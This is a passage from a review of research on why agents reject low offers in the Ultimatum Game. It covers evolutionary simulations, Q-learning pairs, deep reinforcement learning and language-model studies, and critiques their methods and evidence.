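Noise can also weaken selection, so that agents often copy strategies that earn less. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, simulate 100 agents, each with an offer p and a threshold q. Every agent plays every other in both roles. Then one randomly chosen agent changes its strategy, usually by copying another agent. The chance that an agent is copied is proportional to e^(βπ), where π is its average payoff and β is the strength of selection. With probability u, the mutation rate, the chosen agent instead takes a new p and q at random between 0 and 1.

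Rand and colleagues treat as representative an example in which β is about 0.16 and u is 0.01. With that β, an agent that earns 0.5 more than another is only about 8 per cent more likely to be copied, whereas it would be about 150 times more likely if β were 10.

When selection is very weak, mean offers and thresholds are both about 0.5. As selection strengthens, both fall towards zero, but thresholds fall faster. At some intermediate strengths, offers average 0.3 to 0.5 and thresholds average 0.2 to 0.35, which are the ranges that Rand and colleagues take from experiments on people. Mutation adds randomness, so a population with a higher mutation rate needs stronger selection to stay in these ranges. A larger population needs weaker selection, because chance has less effect on it.

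Rand and colleagues look at the most common strategy instead of the mean, because random numbers between 0 and 1 also average 0.5. The mean alone therefore can't rule out that the simulated agents are halfway between selfishness and chance. Pure chance would make all strategies equally common. At moderate selection strengths, however, the most common strategy has a threshold above zero and an offer above its threshold.

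For the limit of very weak selection they calculate the commonest strategy exactly. It depends on the population size N multiplied by the mutation rate u. If Nu is at most 1, the commonest strategy offers 1/3 and demands 1/3. Above that, it has

p = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu) and q = 1/(2 + Nu).

When Nu increases from 3 to 10, the offer rises from 0.4 to 0.46 and the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

Mutation has this effect because it determines whom an agent competes against. When mutation is frequent, many strategies are present, and an agent does best by earning as much as possible against a random partner. A proposer does this by offering one half, and a responder by accepting everything. When mutation is rare, at most two strategies are present at a time, and an agent needs only to earn more than its rival.

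Suppose one agent offers x and demands at least x, while its rival offers and demands slightly less. The rival accepts the fairer agent's offer, so the fairer agent keeps 1 − x and the rival gets x. The fairer agent rejects the rival's offer, so neither earns anything from it. The fairer agent therefore earns more than its rival whenever x is below one half, although it would have earned more by accepting the low offer. A higher x beats more rivals but by a smaller margin. Averaged over rivals that also offer exactly what they demand, the margin is 2x − 3x², which is largest at x = 1/3.

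Rejection helps the responder here because it hurts a competitor more. Huck and Oechssler made a related argument in 1999, which Rand and colleagues summarise. In a very small group, where success depends on doing better than the other members, accepting an unfair offer can leave a responder with less than the others. A simple calculation shows that this motive weakens quickly as the group grows. Rejecting a share p lowers the responder's payoff by p and the average payoff of the other n − 1 members by (1 − p)/(n − 1). The responder therefore gains relative to that average only if p is below 1/n, which is a half in a pair, a tenth in a group of ten and a hundredth in a group of 100.

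An experimenter can create this incentive by accident, for example by training two agents against each other and keeping the one with the higher score. An agent trained this way may learn to reject offers of 40 per cent even without noise, reputation or a concern for fairness.

The comparison with people is less convincing than the theory. Rand and colleagues had two parameters to adjust, the human ranges are wide, and the simulated offers vary more than human ones and are more often above half. They also tested the model on 140 people recruited online, who played for 40 cents. People who said it was harder to tell who around them was successful made higher offers and had higher thresholds. People who thought first impressions less accurate made higher offers, but their thresholds did not differ detectably. Both results match the predictions for weaker selection and higher mutation. But each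 test uses a single survey question as a stand-in for conditions during years of social learning, and people who answer differently may also differ in many other ways.

### How the coding of acceptance changes the result

Most of these models give each responder a single threshold, which rules out a responder who accepts an offer of 10 per cent but rejects one of 30. *Rational Constraints and the Evolution of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game* (Tomlin, 2015) tests what happens without this assumption.

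Tomlin's agents can make eleven offers, from zero to the whole sum in steps of 10 per cent, and have a separate probability of accepting each. In one version, these probabilities evolve independently. In the other, an agent must be at least as likely to accept a larger offer as a smaller one. A single threshold satisfies this rule, but so do many smoother patterns. Agents leave offspring in proportion to their earnings. Tomlin ran 1,000 populations for 500,000 generations under each set of conditions.

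The most common offer was 10 per cent (the smallest above zero) with independent probabilities, and 30 or 40 per cent with the ordering rule, depending on population size. Varying the mutation rate from 1 to 40 per cent made no appreciable difference, and neither did changing the starting point. Populations under the ordering rule moved to offers of 30 per cent even when all proposers began by offering 10 per cent and all responders began by accepting it. Gale and colleagues' populations could not leave that situation.

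Tomlin's control runs, in which earnings had no effect on reproduction, help to explain the difference. When the probabilities of accepting each offer were independent, they all drifted to about 50 per cent. Under the ordering rule, they rose steadily from 7 per cent for an offer of nothing to about 90 per cent for the whole sum. The rule therefore produces responders who reject low offers more often than high ones even without selection.

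Proposers then adapt to how responders behave. If responders accept every offer half the time, an offer of 10 per cent earns the proposer 45 per cent of the sum on average, and an equal split earns 25 per cent. If responders accept 10 per cent offers about 15 per cent of the time and equal splits about half the time, the low offer earns under 14 per cent and the equal split about 25 per cent. In the second case, proposers move towards the middle, so responders receive few low offers and selection has little chance to undo a pattern that the coding produced.

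The ordering rule may describe people reasonably well, and the acceptance rates that evolved under it are closer to human ones. However, individual agents' acceptance rates rose gradually with the size of the offer, whereas a threshold would make them jump from 0 to 100 per cent at one point.

Researchers who find rejection in artificial agents should therefore check how their program represents offers. A learner that stores a separate value for each offer resembles Tomlin's independent version. A learner with one adjustable threshold has the ordering built in, and a neural network that treats similar offers alike may fall between the two. If rejection disappears when the same agents learn about each offer separately, the original representation at least partly caused it.

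### A minority of fixed artificial agents

Other members of a population can also sustain rejection. In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) simulate 100 "human" agents who imitate successful peers. One interaction in ten is with an artificial agent whose rule never changes. The larger an offer is, the more likely the artificial agents are to accept it. As proposers, they estimate each partner's threshold and offer that amount.

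This can lead to three outcomes. The human agents may become fairer to everyone, or they may end up offering and demanding nothing, as they would without the artificial agents. Or they may make moderate offers but raise their thresholds as far as they can, so that they accept the artificial agents' offers and reject one another's. Higher thresholds benefit the human agents because the artificial agents meet them, and this part of the mechanism closely resembles reputation. But the human agents gain nothing by rejecting one another, which happens only because each uses one threshold for both kinds of partner.

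### Telling drift from reputation

To test whether agents reject low offers because of reputation, it is safer to train new agents whose records are never visible than to hide the records of agents already trained. A trained agent that cannot tell whether its record is visible will keep its old threshold for a while after the record is hidden. If the new agents still reject low offers, reputation cannot be the reason.

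Longer training helps only if responders keep receiving low offers. A population whose high thresholds persist through drift can keep them indefinitely, because proposers no longer make the low offers that would test them. The experimenter should therefore make proposers offer too little by mistake more often, while leaving them free to respond to responders' records. In the table of noise levels above, raising proposer noise from 0.1 to 10 per cent, with responder noise at 0.1 per cent, lowers the offer from 7 to 1. Where a reputation for toughness benefits responders, more frequent mistakes by proposers should make little difference to whether responders reject.

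Larger losses from rejecting should also discourage an agent that rejects by mistake. In Rand and colleagues' model, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as making selection ten times stronger, which pushes offers and thresholds towards zero. A larger sum doesn't change the break-even condition for reputation, which depends only on the ratio of the low offer to the later one. But in Gale and colleagues' model, larger payoffs make noise less important for both sides together, and the offer depends mainly on how noisy one side is relative to the other. Rejection that survives a tenfold increase in the sum could therefore still come from drift, so the flood of low offers is the better test.

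## Reinforcement learners that come to reject low offers

Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the future rewards an action will lead to. An agent that uses it can learn from its own experience that giving up a small share now brings larger shares later. Imitators, which copy whoever is earning the most now, and Roth and Erev's learners, which repeat actions that earned money in the past, make no such estimate. In some simulations, Q-learners whose only reward is money come to reject low offers. Whether they do depends on how much weight they give to future rewards and on what the proposer can observe.

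### How Q-learning counts later rewards

A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in, called a state, and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates everything the agent will earn if it takes action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. In each round the agent usually takes the action with the highest entry in the current row, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. It then updates the entry it has just used:

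Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[reward + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in its row. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the old entry is 2. If the round earns 0.3 and the highest entry in the row for s′ is 3, the bracket equals 0.3 + 2.7 = 3. The entry then moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 3, to 2.1.

With a γ of 0.9, the table entry for a responder who gets 0.3 in every round settles at 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 after many rounds. For one who gets 0.5 in every round, it settles at 5. If the responder rejects one offer of 0.3 and gets 0.5 in every later round, the rejection is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than 3. With a γ of 0.1, the same rejection is worth about 0.06 and accepting is worth 0.33. The learner never calculates this break-even condition for rejecting a low offer to get better ones later. It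 only has to try rejecting and get better offers afterwards, often enough for the table to reflect this.

### Two learners and three possible offers

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, applied Q-learning to two players who repeatedly divide a sum of 1. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chooses its acceptance threshold from the same three values before seeing the offer. The state consists of the previous round's offer and threshold, so there are nine states. In the state (0.3, 0.5), for example, the responder has just rejected a low offer. The players alternate between the two roles, and each has one Q-table for proposing and another for responding.

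The tables start with random entries between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01. Zheng and colleagues let each pair play 100 million rounds before measuring its behaviour, and repeated this with 100 pairs for each setting.

Equal splits dominate when α is small and γ is large, as with 0.1 and 0.9. These are agents that keep most of what they have learned and care about later rounds. To see how play moves between states in other cases, Zheng and colleagues raised ε to 0.1 and compared four combinations:

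| Learning rate α | Discount factor γ | Where play settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly offers and thresholds of 0.5, otherwise both at 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Offers and thresholds of 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Unstable play, in which responders who would take 0.3 often get 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Thresholds of 0.3 and almost random offers |

The size of the low offer also matters. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, nearly all offers and thresholds are at 0.5 when the low offer is 0.1. When the low offer is 0.25, about 80 per cent are at 0.5 and 20 per cent are at 0.25. When it is 0.45, the two values are about equally common. The size of the generous offer makes hardly any difference, because players almost never offer or demand it.

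Zheng and colleagues say that their agents, much like people, reject offers below 20 per cent with a probability of 80 per cent. But this figure is the share of responders whose threshold is above the low offer. Proposers hardly ever make low offers at those settings, so the figure reflects what responders would do if they received one. Human rejection rates mostly come from offers that somebody actually made, or from minimums stated by people who had not played thousands of rounds with the same partner.

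### Learning to make deals

Zheng and colleagues divide the learning into two phases. In the first, the players stop making choices that lead to failed deals.

At the start, all three offers and all three thresholds are about equally common, so a third of rounds end in rejection. Responders accept an offer of 0.5 two times in three, which earns the proposer 0.33 on average. They accept an offer of 0.3 one time in three, which earns 0.23, and always accept an offer of 0.8, which earns only 0.2. So even before responders have learned anything, a proposer does best by offering half.

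Responders give up the threshold of 0.8 first, because it leads them to reject most offers and earns them the least. Proposers then have no reason to offer 0.8. The combination of a 0.3 offer and a 0.5 threshold also disappears, since it never produces a deal. Three combinations of offer and threshold remain: (0.5, 0.5), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3). In the last of these, the responder gets half but would have accepted 0.3.

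This takes about 60,000 rounds, after which nearly every offer leads to a deal, so most of the earnings that responders lose by rejecting low offers are lost during learning. Once a pair has settled on equal splits, the proposer makes a low offer only when it picks an action at random. With ε at 0.01, it makes a low offer about once in 300 rounds. A responder that rejects this offer loses 0.3, which averages 0.001 per round, compared with earnings of about 0.5 per round.

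People reject low offers in their first game, and no laboratory experiment has them play 60,000 rounds. If this kind of learning explains why people reject low offers, it must have happened before the experiment, over years of everyday bargaining, and the simulations can't show that it did.

### From low splits to equal ones

In the second phase, the three remaining combinations compete. The most common path leads from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.3) and then to (0.5, 0.5).

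In the state (0.5, 0.3), the responder gets half whether its threshold is 0.3 or 0.5, so its immediate reward gives it no reason to raise the threshold. Each time it uses 0.3, it reinforces the entry for 0.3. Sooner or later the proposer tries offering 0.3, finds that the responder accepts it, and earns 0.7 instead of 0.5, so the pair moves to (0.3, 0.3).

There the responder can gain by raising its threshold. When it raises the threshold to 0.5, it rejects the next offer of 0.3 and both players earn nothing. The proposer may then raise its offer to 0.5, in which case both players earn 0.5 in every round and their tables increasingly favour staying there. If the proposer keeps offering 0.3, the responder earns nothing with its higher threshold and goes back to 0.3, and the unequal split becomes stable. Pairs can also move the other way early on, when a responder at (0.5, 0.5) tries a threshold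 of 0.3 and the proposer lowers its offer to take advantage.

Most pairs eventually settle on one of two splits, depending partly on chance, and few keep switching between them. The averages therefore mostly reflect how many pairs settled on each split. Zheng and colleagues call this branching, because random exploration rarely changes a preference once it has formed.

Their calculation for the proposer helps to explain why. If the responder has always accepted 0.3, the proposer's entry for the low offer is 0.7/(1 − γ), or 7 when γ is 0.9. Equal splits in every round would be worth 0.5/(1 − γ), or 5. Suppose the responder now rejects once and the proposer expects equal splits afterwards. With α at 0.1, the entry for the low offer falls to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 5) = 6.75. That is still well above 5, so the proposer's preference for the low offer survives. A single rejection is enough to overturn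 it only if

α ≥ 0.2/(0.7 − 0.5γ).

When γ is 0.9, α must be at least 0.8. A proposer that learns this fast also forgets fast, which is one reason play is unstable in the third row of the table. Zheng and colleagues report that this boundary matches their simulations closely except when γ is near 1, where they suspect learning had not finished.

Zheng and colleagues could not derive a matching boundary for the responder, but one follows from the break-even condition, which requires γ to be at least the low offer divided by the later one. They mention two settings in which low and equal splits are about equally common, and both lie on this boundary. The low offer is 0.3 in the first, where γ is 0.6 (0.3/0.5), and 0.45 in the second, where γ is 0.9 (0.45/0.5). These cases suggest that the responders reject low offers for the reason the reputation account gives. However, two cases are not much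 evidence, and the share of equal splits falls gradually as the low offer rises, with no sudden drop at the boundary.

The results with a γ of 0.1 support the same conclusion. Those agents end up accepting 0.3, even though they have the same learning rate and random start as the agents that settle on equal splits, and also meet proposers who initially do best by offering half. Slow learning and noise alone therefore cannot explain why the more patient agents keep a threshold of 0.5. Because Zheng and colleagues changed γ for both players at once, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a patient responder from that of a patient proposer.

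### Whether reputation is really absent

Zheng and colleagues instead argue that the drive to maximise long-run rewards is enough to produce fairness, without outside factors such as reputation. This is true in the narrow sense that their agents earn only money, imitate nobody and carry no separate reputation score. But the simulations meet all three requirements of the reputation account. A large γ makes the responder value the future, the state and the endless pairing let the proposer know what the responder did, and the proposer can then learn to offer more to a tough responder.

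The state includes the responder's threshold even after a successful deal, so a proposer whose offer of 0.5 was accepted can tell whether the responder would have taken 0.3. A human proposer would know only that the responder will take 0.5. Van Schoor objected that in earlier models, soft responders look the same as tough ones once everyone makes high offers. In this model, proposers can always tell them apart, so a responder that lowers its threshold risks a lower offer in the next round.

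This description best fits the version with fixed roles. In the main version, the players swap roles after every round, so the threshold in the state belongs to the player who is now proposing. The responder's last threshold was set one round before that, and it can influence the next offer to that player only through what both players did in between. Zheng and colleagues found very similar results with alternating, random and fixed roles, so swapping roles does not seem to matter much.

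The two players also never change partners. Each has millions of rounds to recover what it lost by rejecting low offers, and the player that learns from those rejections also makes the next offers. Fehr and Fischbacher's participants, by contrast, met a new partner in each game.

Choosing a threshold before seeing the offer also helps high thresholds persist. A responder that chooses 0.5 loses nothing as long as the proposer offers 0.5. It never has to see an offer of 0.3 and reject it, as a person answering yes or no would.

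The most direct test of the claim is *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team. It used fixed roles, the same three offers, and the settings that had favoured equal splits, with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9. When the proposer's state included the responder's last threshold, about 85 per cent of offers and thresholds were at 0.5. When the state contained only the proposer's own last offer and money was the only reward, equal splits disappeared and both players settled on 0.3.

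Responders were no longer tough when proposers lacked information about them, even though the agents were just as patient and the same pairs kept meeting. Patience and repetition are therefore not enough to make responders tough. Zhang and colleagues conclude that what players perceive has a dramatic effect on the outcome. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that reputation is unnecessary.

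The proposer in their second version has less information than a human proposer would in a real game. A human knows whether the responder accepted the last offer, but this proposer's state doesn't record that. It can learn about a rejection only through the reward of zero, which slowly changes its table. Neither paper tests a proposer that remembers its last offer and whether it was accepted but doesn't know the responder's threshold. That would be the fairest model of an ordinary repeated ultimatum game, and whether rejection would persist in it is an open question.

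### Players on a lattice

Researchers have also placed Q-learners on lattices, where each player interacts only with its neighbours. Zheng and colleagues used a line of 50 players, each with two neighbours. With the same settings as before, players in the long run chose the equal split more than 80 per cent of the time and the low one otherwise.

This shows less about populations than it seems to, because each player has separate tables for each neighbour, and what it learns from one doesn't directly affect how it treats the other. The lattice is therefore close to a collection of separate two-player games, so the same result is to be expected. For reputations to spread between strangers, players would have to learn how a responder treated someone else.

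*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes another spatial model, which Wu, Shen, Wang and Wan published in 2025. Its players sit on a two-dimensional lattice and learn whether to raise, lower or keep their current offer and threshold, rather than choosing between fixed offers. Two sensitivity factors set the size of the changes, and offers and thresholds become fairer when the two factors are unequal. The players also reach fairer outcomes than similar players who imitate their neighbours. Outcomes are again fairer when α is small and γ is large.

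This makes it less likely that the result depends on having only three possible offers. The question about reputation remains open because the review's short account does not specify what the players observe about their neighbours. However, players meet the same few neighbours repeatedly, which alone gives a responder some reason to account for how those neighbours will treat it later.

The review repeats the claim that fairness needs no outside factors, but it is more cautious about what the simulations show. Zheng and colleagues write that the choice of state is a central problem, because real people have incomplete information and limited memory. They add that behavioural experiments have not yet directly tested the approach's basic principles, and that other learning models may reproduce the same patterns. The last point is especially relevant to the ultimatum game, where weak selection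 and drift can also produce generous offers and high thresholds, so matching average human behaviour is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Experiments on people could help if they varied the factors that are decisive in the models. The review mentions an experiment by Engle-Warnick and Slonim on a repeated trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand over money and the other decides whether to return some of it. Experienced players trusted each other much less when they knew how many rounds there would be. This supports the idea that people take future rewards into account, but the trust game doesn't involve rejecting offers.

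### Adding fairness to the reward

Zhang and colleagues mainly aimed to build a dislike of unequal payoffs into Q-learning. Each agent keeps two tables, one for money and one for fairness. Both players receive a fairness reward, for example 0.2, whenever their payoffs are equal. To choose an action, an agent adds the two tables, weighting fairness by ω and money by 1 − ω.

As the weight on fairness increases, proposers become steadily fairer, until they almost always offer half. Responders' thresholds fall and then recover, rather than rising steadily. Most responders have a threshold of 0.5 when the weight is low, 0.3 when it is moderate, and 0.5 again when it is higher. Zhang and colleagues call the responders in the middle range "forgiving", because they accept the occasional low offer from a proposer who normally offers half.

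The reversal is easier to understand from what a responder scores in a single round. A rejection leaves both players with zero, and since zero equals zero, it also earns the fairness reward. With a fairness reward of 0.2, a responder facing an offer of 0.3 scores as follows:

| Weight on fairness ω | Accepting 0.3 | Rejecting 0.3 | More common threshold in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
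| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

At a weight of 0.2, accepting a low offer scores much higher than rejecting it in the current round, yet most responders have a threshold of 0.5. Rejecting low offers brings them better offers later, as it does when money is the only reward. At a weight of 0.5, an accepted low offer and an accepted equal split both score 0.35 for the proposer, so even a small risk of rejection makes the equal split the better choice. The responder no longer needs to reject low offers to get a good one, and when the proposer offers 0.3 by mistake, accepting scores more than rejecting.

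At a weight of 0.8, rejecting scores higher than accepting in the current round, even if it has no effect on later offers. The two options score the same at a weight of 0.6, between the second and third cases. A larger fairness reward lowers this weight, for example to 0.375 for a reward of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also find that the changes happen at lower weights when the reward is larger.

The same threshold of 0.5 can therefore have two different causes. At a weight of 0.2, the responder rejects low offers mainly to get better ones later, and at 0.8 it rejects them because its reward favours equality. The two are hard to tell apart from play alone, since in both cases responders mostly demand half and mostly get it.

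Under the model's definition of fairness, an agent that cares only about fairness does as well with a threshold of 0.8 as with any other, because rejecting an equal split still leaves both players with equal payoffs. All three thresholds then become about equally common. Most people who dislike unfair offers would not consider it fair to destroy an equal split, so the results for very high weights on fairness are little evidence of human motives.

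Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which only responders had the fairness motive. The proposer's reward depended only on money, and it remembered only its own last offer, as in the version where equal splits disappeared. As the weight on fairness or the size of the reward increased, both offers and thresholds rose from 0.3 to 0.5. A fairness motive in responders can therefore replace the information that reputation requires, because a proposer whose low offers keep earning nothing does not need to know the responder's record.

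### Deep reinforcement learning

All these learners use small tables and a few possible choices. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle many more situations and can treat similar offers alike. Zheng and colleagues suggest it as a way to allow any offer between 0 and 1. Very little published work does this in the ultimatum game itself.

The closest case is a comparison in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024). The responder is a three-layer network that receives an offer in whole dollars out of $10 and accepts or rejects it. The proposer is a multi-armed bandit, a simple learner that tracks how much each offer earns but has no record of earlier rounds. The two train together, and each one's only reward is the money it receives.

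The responder learns to accept any split, and the proposer learns to offer unfair ones, as the reputation account predicts. The proposer cannot look up the responder's past decisions, and the responder decides on each offer after seeing it. If each game ends with that decision, as the set-up implies, the responder also cannot learn that rejecting an offer in one game leads to a better offer in the next.

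Coletta and colleagues then trained the responder to imitate answers from GPT-4. For each possible offer, they asked GPT-4 ten times what a person called Jerry would do. A responder trained on these answers rejected offers below 20 per cent, and the proposer settled on giving it $2. When the prompt described Jerry as someone who cares a lot about fairness, the proposer settled on offering about half. These agents learned to reject offers entirely from the examples they copied, and the same kind of network never learned to do so when trained on money alone.

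In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained one deep network to make offers and another to decide whether to accept them. The players take turns proposing a division, so a rejection normally leads to a counter-offer, and the amount available shrinks with each round. The ultimatum game is the special case with only one round.

Chang trained the networks against each other and against fixed strategies, some of which concede on a timetable while others match the concessions they receive. The networks learned to exploit the weaknesses of the timetable strategies. Against some of the strategies that match concessions, they reached fairer divisions by making threats that would not be worth carrying out, which Chang compares to reputation-based strategies in evolutionary models. A network that rejects an offer in this game can still get a better one moments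 later from the same opponent, so its rejections are closer to ordinary haggling than to turning down the only offer it will get.

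## What language models accept, reject and offer

Coletta and colleagues' responder learned to reject low offers by copying GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 has no reputation at stake in a single anonymous game, so if it rejects a low offer, the cause must be its training, the wording of the question or the randomness in how models generate text.

### The first acceptance curves

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) reported some of the earliest results in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They wrote a short scenario in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4 of it, and ended the text just before her decision. They then measured the probability each model assigned to "accept" and "reject" as the next word. They tested every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 with 10,000 pairs of names, using five OpenAI models that are now long obsolete.

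The largest of the five, text-davinci-002, produced a curve close to the human one. Its simulated responders almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing, though acceptance rates for offers in between also depended on the players' names. The smaller models had flat curves. Their responders were about as likely to reject an equal split as a low offer, which fits the noise explanation.

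The human-like curve is weaker evidence about the model's own choices than it looks, because the model was predicting what Ms. Huang would do. A model that predicts people well should have her reject low offers, whatever it would do with an offer of its own. The model may also have learned the human results in training. Aher and colleagues say that the models' training text almost certainly described the experiments they used. They wrote new variants of the other three experiments for that reason, but kept the ultimatum game in its standard form.

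### GPT-4 in both roles

In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had two copies of GPT-4 play five-round games against each other, with $100 to divide in each round. Guo told each copy to pretend to be a human who maximises payoffs, thinks strategically and is either selfish or concerned with fairness. Each combination played 100 games.

| Proposer | Responder | Mean offer out of $100 | Offers rejected |
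|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 28.6 | 5.0% |
| Selfish | Fair | 30.9 | 17.8% |
| Fair | Selfish | 38.8 | 0.6% |
| Fair | Fair | 40.3 | 4.4% |

The fair proposers' offers and the 17.8 per cent rejection rate are close to the human averages in Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis. But the timing of the rejections suggests a different motive from the one usually attributed to people. Across all 400 games, GPT-4 rejected two offers in the first round, 72 in the third (about half of the total) and only one in the last. The last round is the most like a single game, because a rejection then can't improve any later offer.

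Guo asked for a reason with every decision and used GPT-4 to sort the reasons, checking a random sample by hand. The reasons for all 72 third-round rejections included the hope of better offers later, and about 80 per cent also included falling offers. In the last two rounds, GPT-4 accepted 322 offers of $30 or less, and each time one of its reasons was that something is better than nothing. The hope of better offers was realistic, because proposers raised their next offer by $4 to $8 after a rejection and cut it by about $1 to $4 after an acceptance.

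GPT-4 rejected offers more often when told to care about fairness, but hardly ever when rejecting could not benefit it later, possibly because every copy was also told to maximise its payoffs. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) also found that GPT-4 made the rational moves in the classic game. It did so less consistently in a version with a third turn, where the second player makes the last offer and the first player decides whether to accept it. GPT-4 may have learned the textbook answer without the reasoning behind it.

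### Six models without personas

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) is the most detailed study of single games without personas. Araujo and Uhlig tested GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and five models that anyone can download and run: two Llama models from Meta, Gemma 3 from Google, Mistral 7B, and a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from (trained on the output of) its larger model R1.

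Araujo and Uhlig varied the sum ($10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000), whether the model played for itself or advised a human, and whether the other player was a human or another AI. This gave 16 versions of the game for each role. They ran each version at least 50 times with each model, starting afresh each time so that no answer could influence the next.

Proposers stated how much to keep and how much to give. Responders stated the lowest share that they would accept, or that the human should accept, as a number between 0 and 1, without seeing an offer. In people, asking for a minimum in this way is associated with rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher.

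| Model | Mean acceptance threshold | Mean offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 23% |
| DeepSeek distill 32B | 16% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 62% |

GPT-5 mini would accept as little as about two cents out of $10, which is very close to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mistral 7B would on average reject anything much below half, although its answers vary a great deal. All six models offer more than the minimum they would accept, as people do. They otherwise differ so much that a researcher who tested only one could have concluded that language models are selfish, human-like or excessively generous.

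The averages also depend on which answers were kept. Araujo and Uhlig discarded incomplete answers and those in which the two amounts did not add up to the sum being split. They limited answers to 200 tokens (pieces of words), or 2,000 for the DeepSeek model, which writes out long deliberations before answering. Fifty answers to each of 16 versions would make 800, but only 597 of Llama 3.2 3B's answers as a responder remain, so at least a quarter are missing. For the DeepSeek responder, the regressions contain no estimate for games between two humans, which suggests that none of those answers were usable. These gaps are unlikely to be random, because a model that deliberates longer over a case is more likely to reach the token limit.

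### The size of the sum

Every model except GPT-5 mini offered a share that depended on the size of the sum, though in theory it should make no difference. The table gives Araujo and Uhlig's estimates in percentage points. Brackets mark estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates in the last two columns account for the size of the sum.

| Model | Offer, per tenfold larger sum | Threshold, per tenfold larger sum | Offer when advising a human | Offer when the responder is human |
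|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | (+0.3) | (0.0) | −10.2 | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −9.3 | +2.7 | −71.6 | (−1.8) |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.7 | −5.8 | (−1.1) | −23.6 |
| DeepSeek distill 32B | −5.1 | −6.6 | −12.8 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −13.2 | −4.9 | −5.3 | +12.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.5 | (+0.4) | (+0.9) | +6.6 |

Four models offer a smaller share as the sum grows, and three lower their thresholds for accepting an offer. When the sum rises from $10 to $10,000, the fitted threshold falls from 24 to 4 per cent for the DeepSeek model and from 20 to 3 per cent for Gemma. Araujo and Uhlig interpret this as a move towards rational play when more is at stake. People also reject offers less often when the sum is large.

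Some of Llama 3.3 70B's results are exactly what a constant $1 would produce. When the model advises a human who faces an AI, its fitted offer is 7.41 per cent of the sum at $10 and falls by 3.09 percentage points with each tenfold increase. An offer of $1 every time would be 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent of the four sums, and the best straight line through those points has the same starting value and slope. That line also describes the model's threshold when exactly one of the two players is human. The model seems to use $1 as a minimum whatever the sum, so the falling share need not reflect any sensitivity to the stakes.

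### Who is playing whom

The effects of the sum and of the players' identities are also hard to separate, because most of these models behave differently in each combination of the two. The DeepSeek model offers humans about half at every sum. When it advises a human who faces an AI, it suggests offering 10 per cent at every sum. The sum matters much only when the model plays for itself against another AI, where its fitted offer falls from 54 per cent of $10 to 6 per cent of $10,000.

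Gemma's rising offers also come mainly from one combination, in which it advises a human who faces an AI. There the fitted offer rises from zero at $10 to 86 per cent of the sum at $10,000. When Araujo and Uhlig let the effect of the sum differ between combinations, their equations account for 84 to 94 per cent of the variation in offers for four of the models. Offers from GPT-5 mini and Mistral remain much harder to predict.

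The largest effect is the drop of about 72 points in Llama 3.3 70B's offers when it advises a human instead of acting for itself. Its mean offer of 44 per cent, which looks human in the first table, is an average of very generous offers and very selfish ones. Out of $10, it offers another AI about $9 when acting for itself, but advises a human to offer the AI about $1.

The model may be maximising its user's money but not its own, though the prompts' wording could also explain the difference. Only the advice prompt begins by asking for help with "an economic problem", which could easily steer a model towards the textbook answer. The figures of $9 and $1 are also mirror images, as they would be if the model sometimes confused the amount to keep with the amount to give. Araujo and Uhlig argue that offers above half are not errors, because the reasons written alongside them support generosity.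 Those reasons make a mix-up less likely, but a rerun with differently labelled amounts would be a better test.

As a responder, Llama 3.3 70B demands a large share only when it plays for itself against another AI and the sum is large. In that pairing, its fitted threshold rises from 2 per cent of $10 to 53 per cent of $10,000. Llama 3.2 3B does roughly the opposite, accepting low offers when both players are AIs and demanding at least half when a human is on either side. A stable dislike of unequal payoffs would be unlikely to produce both patterns.

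### How much payoff the proposers give up

Araujo and Uhlig also measure how much money these proposers forgo. They first estimate the responder's threshold. The most the proposer could have earned is the sum minus that threshold, and the forgone payoff is the share of this maximum that the proposer fails to earn. If the sum is 10 and the threshold is 2.5, the maximum is 7.5. A proposer who offers 5 keeps 5 and forgoes a third of the maximum. One who offers 9 forgoes 87 per cent, and one who offers 2 forgoes everything because the responder rejects the offer.

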